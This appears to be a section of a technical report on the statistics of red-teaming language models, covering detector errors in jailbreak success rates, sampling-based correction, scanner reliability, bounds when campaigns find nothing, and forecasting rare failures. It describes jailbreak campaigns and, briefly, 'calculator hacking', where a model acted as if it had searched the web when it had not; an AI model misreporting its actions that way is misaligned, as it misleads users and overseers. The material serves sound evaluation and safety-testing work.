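
If a detector has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one of 1,000 harmless responses is 63%. A campaign with 100 goals and 1,000 attempts at each would therefore report an attack success rate of about 63% against a target that never failed. Keeping that figure below 5% would require a detector that wrongly flags no more than about one harmless response in 20,000.

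The correction formula helps little once the campaign has combined the attempts for each goal. Suppose every goal had a real failure in one of every 1,000 responses and the detector had 80% recall. The campaign would then flag 83% of the goals, compared with 63% if there were no real failures. With 100 goals, chance alone can produce much of that difference. The tester should therefore correct the rate per attempt, or have people check the flags before counting goals. The campaign with no real failures would produce only about 100 flags, which take less than an hour to read.

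Some false alarms occur because the judge gives different verdicts on the same response. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes running the judge several times and counting a success only if every verdict is "harmful". If a harmless response receives that verdict 10% of the time, three independent calls reduce the chance of a false alarm to 0.1%. But this doesn't help when the judge misclassifies a response every time, and it misses more of the real failures on which the judge's verdicts vary.

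Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much repeated sampling can change the measured success rate. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. With one response per request, neither a keyword rule nor a Qwen3 judge recorded a success. With 100 responses per request, the ASR was 100% according to the keyword rule and 50% according to the judge. Some of these successes may be real ones that a single response would not have revealed. However, if the judge scored all 100 responses, a false-positive rate of 0.7% per response would be enough to produce the 50% on its own.

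Repeated attempts raise the reported success rate even with a perfect detector. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a 2023 comparison in which Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of goals and a rival method, GCG, succeeded on 31%. Generation Exploitation sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings and kept the most promising of the 392. GCG spent 500 steps improving its prompt but sampled only one response to the final version. The two percentages measure different things, so they do not show which method is better. A fairer test would also have tried 392 of the prompts that GCG produced along the way.

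When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, the success rate for a single response stayed at around 20% at most settings. The chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with the randomness of the responses. Two extreme cases show how this can happen:

| | Success with one response | Success within 49 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 requests always succeed, and the rest never do | 20% | 20% |
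| Each of 100 requests succeeds 20% of the time | 20% | Almost 100% |

More randomness moved the target from the first case towards the second. The average response was no more harmful, but more requests had some chance of success.

This also explains why plain prompts did so well in the experiment described earlier, where 83% succeeded at least once in 50 tries. The best jailbreak in the original study reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and most others were below 60%. The comparison is rough because the judges differed, but a tester who reports the best of many attempts should also report the result for the same number of plain requests.

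Changing how many responses each attack gets can also reverse a ranking. In Nguyen and colleagues' main test on the model Vicuna, an attack that rewrites requests had a success rate 32 percentage points higher than one that uses a fictional story, but the rewriting attack got up to 25 responses per goal and the story attack got one. When both got up to five, the rewriting attack's success rate was 50 points lower. The researchers had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

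### Estimating the rate from two samples

Testers often don't know a detector's error rates on their own campaign. They can still estimate the true success rate by having people label a random sample of the flagged responses and another of the unflagged ones.

Suppose a campaign produces 100,000 responses and the detector flags 2,000. People read 200 of the flagged responses and confirm 120 as failures. They also read 400 of the 98,000 unflagged responses and find two failures. The tester then scales each failure count up to the size of its group.

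| Group | Responses | Labelled | Failures found | Estimated failures | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 200 | 120 | 1,200 | 1,060 to 1,340 |
| Discards | 98,000 | 400 | 2 | 490 | 60 to 1,760 |
| Total | 100,000 | 600 | 122 | 1,690 | about 1,240 to 2,970 |

The estimated true rate is 1.69%, compared with a raw ASR of 2.0%. Correcting only for precision, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does, would give 2.0% × 0.6 = 1.2%. That is a reasonable estimate of how many flags are real, but it treats every discard as harmless, which here would leave out nearly 30% of the estimated failures.

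Most of the uncertainty comes from the discards. The range for missed failures is 1,700 wide, six times the range for the flagged group, because each failure in the sample of discards represents 245 responses. Reading more flagged responses would barely improve the estimate. If people read 4,000 discards instead of 400 and found 20 failures, the range for missed failures would narrow to 300–760, but the labelling would take about 33 hours.

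The tester can get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by grouping the discards by detector score. Suppose 8,000 scored just below the threshold and 5% of them are failures, while only 0.1% of the other 90,000 are. Reading 200 from each group would give a margin of error for the discards about a third smaller than reading 400 at random. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) shows that grouping helps most when the detector's accuracy varies between groups. The tester has to choose the groups before looking at the labels and weight each result by the size of its group.

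The method also depends on how accurately people label the responses. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, explain that people miss more positive cases when those cases are rare. Failures are rare among the discards, at one response in 200. If reviewers missed a third of them, the real number among the discards would be about 735 instead of 490, and the overall rate would be 1.9%. In Epping and Caplin's field experiment, labellers missed fewer rare cases when their feedback contained a balanced mix of positive and negative examples, and when they gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Mixing the flagged and unflagged samples, without showing reviewers which are which, should help for the same reason.

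The corrected rate of 1.69% describes the attempts this campaign made, not the chance that an ordinary user will see a harmful response. An attacker that aimed most of its attempts at one weakness will produce a higher rate than one that explored widely, even against the same target.

### Prediction-powered inference

The two-sample estimate is a special case of *prediction-powered inference*, a general method for combining many cheap verdicts with a few reliable labels. It starts with the detector's average verdict on all the responses and adds a correction, which Fisch and colleagues call the rectifier:

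estimated rate = ASR + average of (human label − detector's verdict).

A failure counts as 1 and a harmless response as 0, so a missed failure adds 1 to the sum being averaged, a false positive subtracts 1, and a correct verdict adds nothing. In the campaign above, the ASR was 2.0%. An estimated 0.8% of all responses were false positives and 0.49% were misses, so the corrected estimate is 2.0% − 0.8% + 0.49% = 1.69%, as before. The same formula works when the detector gives a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict.

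A later version, PPI++, multiplies the detector's verdicts by a weight. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The best weight depends on how closely the detector's verdicts follow the labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight is equivalent in large samples to the calculation in the previous section, which finds the rate of real failures among flagged and unflagged responses separately, then averages the two rates in proportion to the size of each group.

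The choice of method makes a large difference when failures are rare. The table shows how many labels each method needs to be as precise as 1,000 labels on randomly chosen responses with no detector. It uses variance formulas from Lee and colleagues and from Chen and colleagues, and assumes that the detector has judged so many responses that the uncertainty in the ASR itself is negligible.

| Method | Judge with 80% recall and 5% false positives, true rate 2% | Detector in the 100,000-response campaign |
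|---|---|---|
| Correction from recall and false-positive rate | 4,500 | 1,400 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight of 1 | 2,600 | 780 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 820 | 580 |
| Separate samples, one third of labels on flagged responses | 400 | 450 |

With the first judge, the correction formula gives a much worse estimate than ignoring the judge and labelling a random sample of responses by hand. The judge's false positives outnumber real failures by more than two to one, and the formula subtracts them using an imprecise estimate of how common they are. At a true rate of 2% and a recall of 80%, the formula beats random sampling only if the false-positive rate is below about 1%. Lee and colleagues found something similar for chatbot comparisons, where none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for its corrected verdicts to be more precise than the same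 number of human labels.

One advantage of the correction formula is that a tester can reuse it. If the target improves and failures become rarer, the formula remains valid as long as the detector's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. Prediction-powered inference needs a new random sample for each campaign, because the proportion of flags that are real failures changes with the true failure rate. Lee and colleagues confirmed in simulations that prediction-powered inference gives biased results when the labelled responses contain a different share of positive cases than the unlabelled ones.

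Prediction-powered inference also cannot make up for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 percentage points instead of 4.8.

Its usual confidence intervals can also be too narrow when failures are rare. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which studies a related method that chooses which cases to label, reports that its intervals missed the true value far too often on a dataset of rare events. In the campaign above, the standard approximation would put the number of missed failures between zero and 1,170, while the exact calculation extends to 1,760. Even if 0.5% of the discards were harmful, a sample of 400 would have a 13% chance of containing no failures. The approximation would then give an estimate of zero missed failures with no uncertainty, although there could be more than 700. Testers who find only a handful of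 failures among the discards should use an exact binomial interval.

### An example from a widely used scanner

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, examined how far detector errors affect Garak, an open-source tool that sends standard attacks to a model and reports an ASR for each category. About 82% of its built-in detectors are simple rules, such as searches for certain words. The researchers tested them as follows:

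1. They ran 25 categories of attack against three models: Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini. With up to 100 prompts per category and three runs per model, this produced about 23,000 responses.
2. Garak's own detectors and a Grok-4.1 judge classified the same responses. The researchers marked a category as unstable if the two disagreed on more than 5% of responses.
3. A third model, GPT-5.2, checked the responses in the unstable categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. The researchers used its answers as the reference.
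4. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand to check GPT-5.2.

The detectors disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six of them. In those 22 categories, Garak's detectors agreed with GPT-5.2 on 72% of responses and the Grok judge agreed on 89%. For malware requests, the figures were 21% and 95%. In four categories, however, Garak's detectors agreed with GPT-5.2 more often than the Grok judge did. One of those categories tests whether the target reproduces memorised text, which a search for the exact text can probably identify more reliably than a general judge.

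Adding judges did not improve agreement with GPT-5.2. A majority vote of Grok-4.1, GPT-4o and Phi-4 agreed with it on 88% of responses, slightly less often than Grok-4.1 alone.

The paper plots each ASR with bars of up to 33 percentage points in either direction. Their length is the share of responses on which the Grok judge and GPT-5.2 disagreed, so they are not confidence intervals, and a larger sample would not shorten them. If the two models disagreed on 20% of responses, their ASRs could differ by up to 20 points, but the ASRs would be identical if half the disagreements went each way. The bars also do not include mistakes that both models made.

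A reader also can't use the 72% or 89% to correct an ASR, because the correction requires recall and the false-positive rate separately. The same accuracy can result from quite different errors, as the two systems with scores of 46% and 60% showed. The hand-labelled sample is more informative because it counts the two kinds of error separately. GPT-5.2 agreed with the researcher on 93% of the 200 responses, with ten false positives and four misses, so it overstated the success rate in that sample by six responses, or 3 percentage points. An error of that size would matter far more in a category where 2% of attacks succeed than in one where half do.

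Better detectors added relatively little to the cost of a scan. The scan itself cost about $15, and using the Grok judge for every unstable category added $5.25. Using the judge to replace only the few detectors it would improve on most raised overall accuracy from 72% to 82% for 15 cents. Accuracy peaked at 90% after 17 replacements and then fell slightly, because the remaining built-in detectors were more accurate than the judge.

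At the earlier price of $0.50 per review, human labels for 200 responses cost $100, about five times as much as the scan with the Grok judge. A tester who scans the same model every week can spread that cost over many scans by reusing the measured error rates until the model, the attacks or the detector changes.

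## Estimating what a campaign missed and judging its report

Many campaigns find no failures. How much this shows about the target's safety depends on the number of attempts, the detector's recall and how the attacker chose its prompts.

### When a campaign finds nothing

In the earlier cost model, an attempt reveals a failure with probability rp, so N independent attempts find nothing with probability of about e^(−rpN). This falls to 5% when rpN is about 3, so after a campaign with no finds the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below

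3 / (rN).

The cascade in the $1,200 example made 500,000 attempts with a joint recall of 0.665. If it found no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 9 in a million.

| Recall for this failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures in 10 million similar attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 in a million | 60 |
| 66.5% | 9 in a million | 90 |
| 5% | 120 in a million | 1,200 |
| 0% | No limit | No limit |

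Testers should use the low end of the plausible range for recall. Using 60% instead of 90%, for instance, raises the bound by half.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound of this kind for real traffic. The researchers, at OpenAI, looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 and found none. They assumed their audit would notice any behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. To keep the total risk of a miss to 5%, each kind could have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The chance is that low when the expected number of appearances is 20, so the bound was 20/700,000, or 0.00286%. The simpler formula with perfect recall would have given a bound about a seventh as high.

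There is little evidence that the audit is sensitive. The audit would have caught one earlier behaviour, "calculator hacking", in which a model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because the behaviour was relatively common.

### When the bound does not apply

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays the same. An attacker that learns breaks both assumptions. Suppose a campaign makes 500,000 attempts by trying each of 500 ideas in 1,000 slightly different wordings. If success depends mainly on the idea, the campaign has made only 500 independent tests. Even with a perfect detector, up to 3/500, or 0.6%, of such ideas could work.

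A tester can keep a valid bound by reserving some attempts for an attacker that never learns from the results. With 50,000 reserved attempts and a recall of 0.665, a tester who finds nothing gets a bound of 90 in a million. This is ten times as high as the bound for 500,000 attempts, but it doesn't depend on what the adaptive attacker did.

The bound also covers only inputs like those in the test. Ordinary users may cause fewer failures than an attacker, or they may do something the attacker never tried. Williams and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether a type of harmful content would become more or less common after a new model's release. Among types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, tests on prompts that had caused trouble before predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, while having the new model answer a random sample of recent user conversations did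 so 92% of the time.

A more capable attacker can also find what the campaign missed. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits its assurance to attackers whose resources are no greater, and whose fuzzer is no more efficient, than the tester's. Cunningham and colleagues report that participants in their bounty programme found no single jailbreak that made the language model behind the two-classifier system answer all eight test questions in full. Experts outside the programme later used automated tools and considerable effort to find jailbreaks that worked across the questions.

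### How fuzzing researchers estimate what remains unseen

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapted a method from ecology to fuzzing. An ecologist who catches many insect species only once can infer that many others remain uncaught. Each fuzzing input is treated as a specimen, and its species is defined by the path it takes through the program and whether it crashes.

The *Good–Turing estimator* of the chance that the next input belongs to a new species is f₁/n, where n is the number of inputs and f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. Removing an input would leave its species missing from the rest of the sample only if no other input belonged to that species. This is true of f₁ of the n inputs, so f₁/n estimates how often another input would belong to a new species.

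Böhme ran AFL for a week on an image library compiled with AddressSanitizer. AFL found no crashes, but the paths it had discovered showed how the search was progressing.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
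| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The last row uses a second estimator, which puts the number of unseen species at about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of species seen twice. After 12 hours, this gave 1,427 unseen paths on top of the 4,944 already found, or 6,371 in total. After a week, the estimated total was 5,408, so the earlier estimate was probably about 18% too high.

A new crash would also count as a new species, so the chance of finding one is at most the chance of finding any new species. This bound is loose. If the inputs were independent, the formula for zero finds would limit the crash rate after 12 hours to about 5 in 100 million, far below 7 in a million. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for deciding when to stop, because it shows whether the fuzzer is still finding new behaviour.

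The estimate can be far too high when one input belongs to many species, for instance when testers count blocks of code instead of whole paths. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth run enters a long, unfamiliar part of the program. The number of blocks seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 runs gives an estimate of 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such block. Three of the 100 runs do, so the estimate is 3%. On real programs, their method had a median error one fifth as large.

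Adaptive search can also cause standard estimators to substantially understate the remaining risk. They assume that the probability of reaching a particular error is constant, but it rises as a fuzzer builds on its discoveries. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this increase *adaptive bias* and proposes estimators that account for it.

Researchers still disagree about how well such estimates work. One proposal is to wait until as many species have appeared once as twice, when adaptive bias is supposedly small. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test this by comparing adaptive and random fuzzers, and by using artificial programs whose reachable code is known. It cites earlier findings that estimators put the total too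 low, whereas *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) says that existing estimators often put it too high.

### Counting kinds of failure in a language model

Testers can apply the same formulas to failure modes. Suppose a campaign makes 10,000 attempts, and people confirm 60 failures and sort them into 12 modes.

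| How often each mode appeared | Number of modes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 14 and 8 times | 3 | 47 |
| Three times | 1 | 3 |
| Twice | 2 | 4 |
| Once | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 60 |

The chance that the next attempt reveals a new mode is about 6/10,000, or one in 1,700. At the cascade's price of $0.0024 per attempt, the next discovery would cost about $4 before human review, so the campaign is probably worth continuing. The second formula gives an estimate of 6²/(2 × 2) = 9 unseen modes, for a total of 21. This estimate is fragile, because it would double to 18 if only one mode had been seen twice, rather than two.

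The results also depend on how people define a failure mode. Software can record the path a program takes, but two reviewers may disagree about whether bad advice on two medicines is one failure mode or two. If they group the six failures that were each the only example of their mode into one mode, no mode has appeared only once, and the estimated chance of finding a new one falls to zero. If they treat all 60 failures as different modes, it rises to 0.6%. Testers should write the sorting rules before they see the results, and have two people sort a sample independently.

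The estimated total excludes failures that the detector never flags. If the target has another 30 failure modes with zero recall, the estimate is still 21. Böhme notes the same limit in fuzzing, where the statistics cover only errors that the sanitizer can detect and inputs that the fuzzer can generate.

An attacker that narrows its search can also make a campaign look complete. The attackers in Tava's experiments increasingly relied on one strategy. Such an attacker produces few new kinds of failure, so the Good–Turing estimate falls even if many kinds remain undiscovered. Attempts from a fixed attacker are a better basis for this estimate too.

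### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A tester can sometimes predict a failure before it happens. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that each prompt has its own probability of causing a failure, even if no sampled response has failed yet. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a sample of prompts from the same source as the prompts expected in use.
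2. Estimate each prompt's failure probability p, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to estimate the highest probability among a much larger number of prompts.

Suppose the most dangerous 1 in 100 prompts have a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.67 for the most dangerous 1 in 10,000 and 1.78 for the most dangerous 1 in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then have a failure probability of about 1.7%, compared with 0.01% for the worst in the sample.

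The line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, which fuzzing researchers also use. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) uses it to estimate how likely a fuzzer is to find a bigger difference between program behaviours than any it has found so far.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. But the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

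Most of these tests needed no judge, because the researchers calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence. This takes little compute but misses responses that give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller test, they sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and searched for a keyword. Using a judge at $0.010 a verdict would have cost at least $10,000. The forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the sample, so they do not cover attackers who adapt to the model.

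*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do step 2 with fewer responses. The method alters the target's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, then weights each response to correct for the change. For example, if 200 of 1,000 responses from the altered model are harmful, and the original model would produce each of them 1/2,000 as often, the original's estimated probability of a harmful response is 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses and judge verdicts. It requires access to the model's weights, and any mistakes by the judge carry over into the estimate.

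Small changes in wording had large effects. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of harm was about one in a million, but for the worst of 25 rewordings it was 19%. Angell and colleagues then used estimates from 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the rest, with good results. The split was random, so versions of the same request were probably in both groups, and requests on new subjects would be a harder test.

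*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only the target's responses. RareTrap scores responses to random prompts, keeps the highest-scoring share of prompts, and explores similar prompts that score at least as high. It repeats this until it reaches the behaviour of interest, then multiplies the shares to estimate how likely the behaviour was under the original random prompts, even though the search has since adapted. If three rounds each keep 10%, and 20% of the final prompts cause the behaviour, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.02%.

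RareTrap produced estimates with as few as 200 responses, but the behaviours were excessive length and repetition, which a program can measure with very little computation. A search for harmful advice would need a judge that could rank responses by how close they come to harm, even when they are far from it. The prompts were random sequences of word fragments, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as failure rates in actual use.

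### Comparing methods at equal cost

Suppose two attack methods each send 1,000 prompts to the target at $0.002 per prompt. A judge costing $0.010 per response reads all 1,000 responses for the first method and only 50 for the second.

| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Target calls | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Judge | $10.00 | $0.50 |
| Total | $12.00 | $2.50 |
| Attempts for $12 | 1,000 | 4,800 |

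If the first method succeeds on 60% of goals and the second on 50%, the first looks better when both make the same number of queries. With equal spending, the second gets another 3,800 attempts and could catch up. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing mismatched success rates to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another.

Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attack prompts, assuming that the expensive one cost 10 to 100 times as much. They picked the better option in 63% of 223 cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

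That budget covered only writing prompts. If a prompt cost $0.001 from the cheap model and $0.010 from the expensive one, and running the target and judge added $0.012 per attempt, each attempt would cost $0.013 or $0.022. The tester could then afford only 1.7 times as many attempts with the cheap model, not ten times as many. Once the budget includes detection, the expensive model may be the better choice.

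The ranking can also change during a campaign. Böhme and Paul designed a hybrid tester that starts with quick random tests and switches to slower systematic ones when it estimates that those will find more errors per unit of time. In simulations, it roughly matched or beat the better of the two methods. A comparison should therefore give results at several budgets.

### Checking a published evaluation

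Fuzzing researchers developed standards for such comparisons. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees, Ruef and colleagues reviewed 32 papers and found problems with every evaluation. They recommended repeating runs, using statistical tests, describing the starting inputs clearly and counting distinct bugs instead of crashes. *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (2024) examined 150 later papers and found that many still neglected statistical tests.

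A reviewer of a red-teaming report can apply similar standards:

1. Find the total budget, the number of attempts and the share of spending that went to detection. The attempts should include failed and abandoned runs.
2. Identify the detector, its version and instructions, and the threshold for a success. Check whether it also guided the search.
3. Look for recall and the false-positive rate for each target and category of harm, not just overall accuracy.
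4. Check whether people read a random sample of the responses that the detector did not flag.
5. Find the stopping rule and when the testers set it. If a campaign stops at its first success and reports one success in n attempts, a true rate of 1% will appear as 4.7% on average.
6. For comparisons, check whether the methods had equal total costs or only equal numbers of queries, and how many times the testers ran each one.
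7. If the campaign found nothing, calculate 3/(rN) with a cautious value for recall.

*Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, gives an example of a simple stopping rule, which is to stop when a fuzzer finds fewer than ten new branches of code in 15 minutes. A red-teaming campaign could stop when finding the next new failure mode is likely to cost more than a set amount.

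### Two evaluations from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's safeguards with human attackers, and Williams and colleagues studied ordinary conversations, but most of the same questions apply to both studies.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 198,000 to 695,000 queries for each system | About 700,000 conversations in the search for new misbehaviour |
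| Detector | Language models score answers against a list of criteria | GPT-5 Thinking reads the conversation and labels the last reply |
| Threshold | At least half an unguarded model's score on more than five of eight questions | At least ten appearances for a new kind of misbehaviour |
| Basis for comparison | Serious vulnerabilities per query, because effort varied | Accuracy of predicted rates |

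Cunningham and colleagues report enough data to check one of their main comparisons. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the previous generation of safeguards, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the single classifier that replaced it. The number found per query fell by about half. But if the two systems were equally vulnerable and the queries independent, chance alone would produce a drop at least this large about a quarter of the time. The evidence is even weaker than this suggests, because attackers refine one idea over many queries, so the queries are not independent.

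They also report that more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions as fully as an unguarded model. If the chance of success were the same in every hour, and the grading missed nothing, this result would still be consistent with an average of one such attack every 570 hours.

Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses, scoring rules and measurement period in advance. They disclose that they revised their predictions after the model's release but before looking at the results, and that they later made two corrections, one of which made their method look worse. In their final analysis, the method scored no better overall than a forecast of no change from the previous model.

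Their published errors suggest how far to trust such forecasts. Most predicted rates were within two to five times the measured rate, but they predicted calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and measured it in 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. They also note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The simulation would have about a 10% chance of including even one example.

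The same grader produced both the predicted rates and the rates measured after release. If it missed half the cases in a category, both rates would be half the true rate, and the forecast would still look accurate. A reviewer who wants to know how often the misbehaviour happens therefore also needs the grader's recall for that category.
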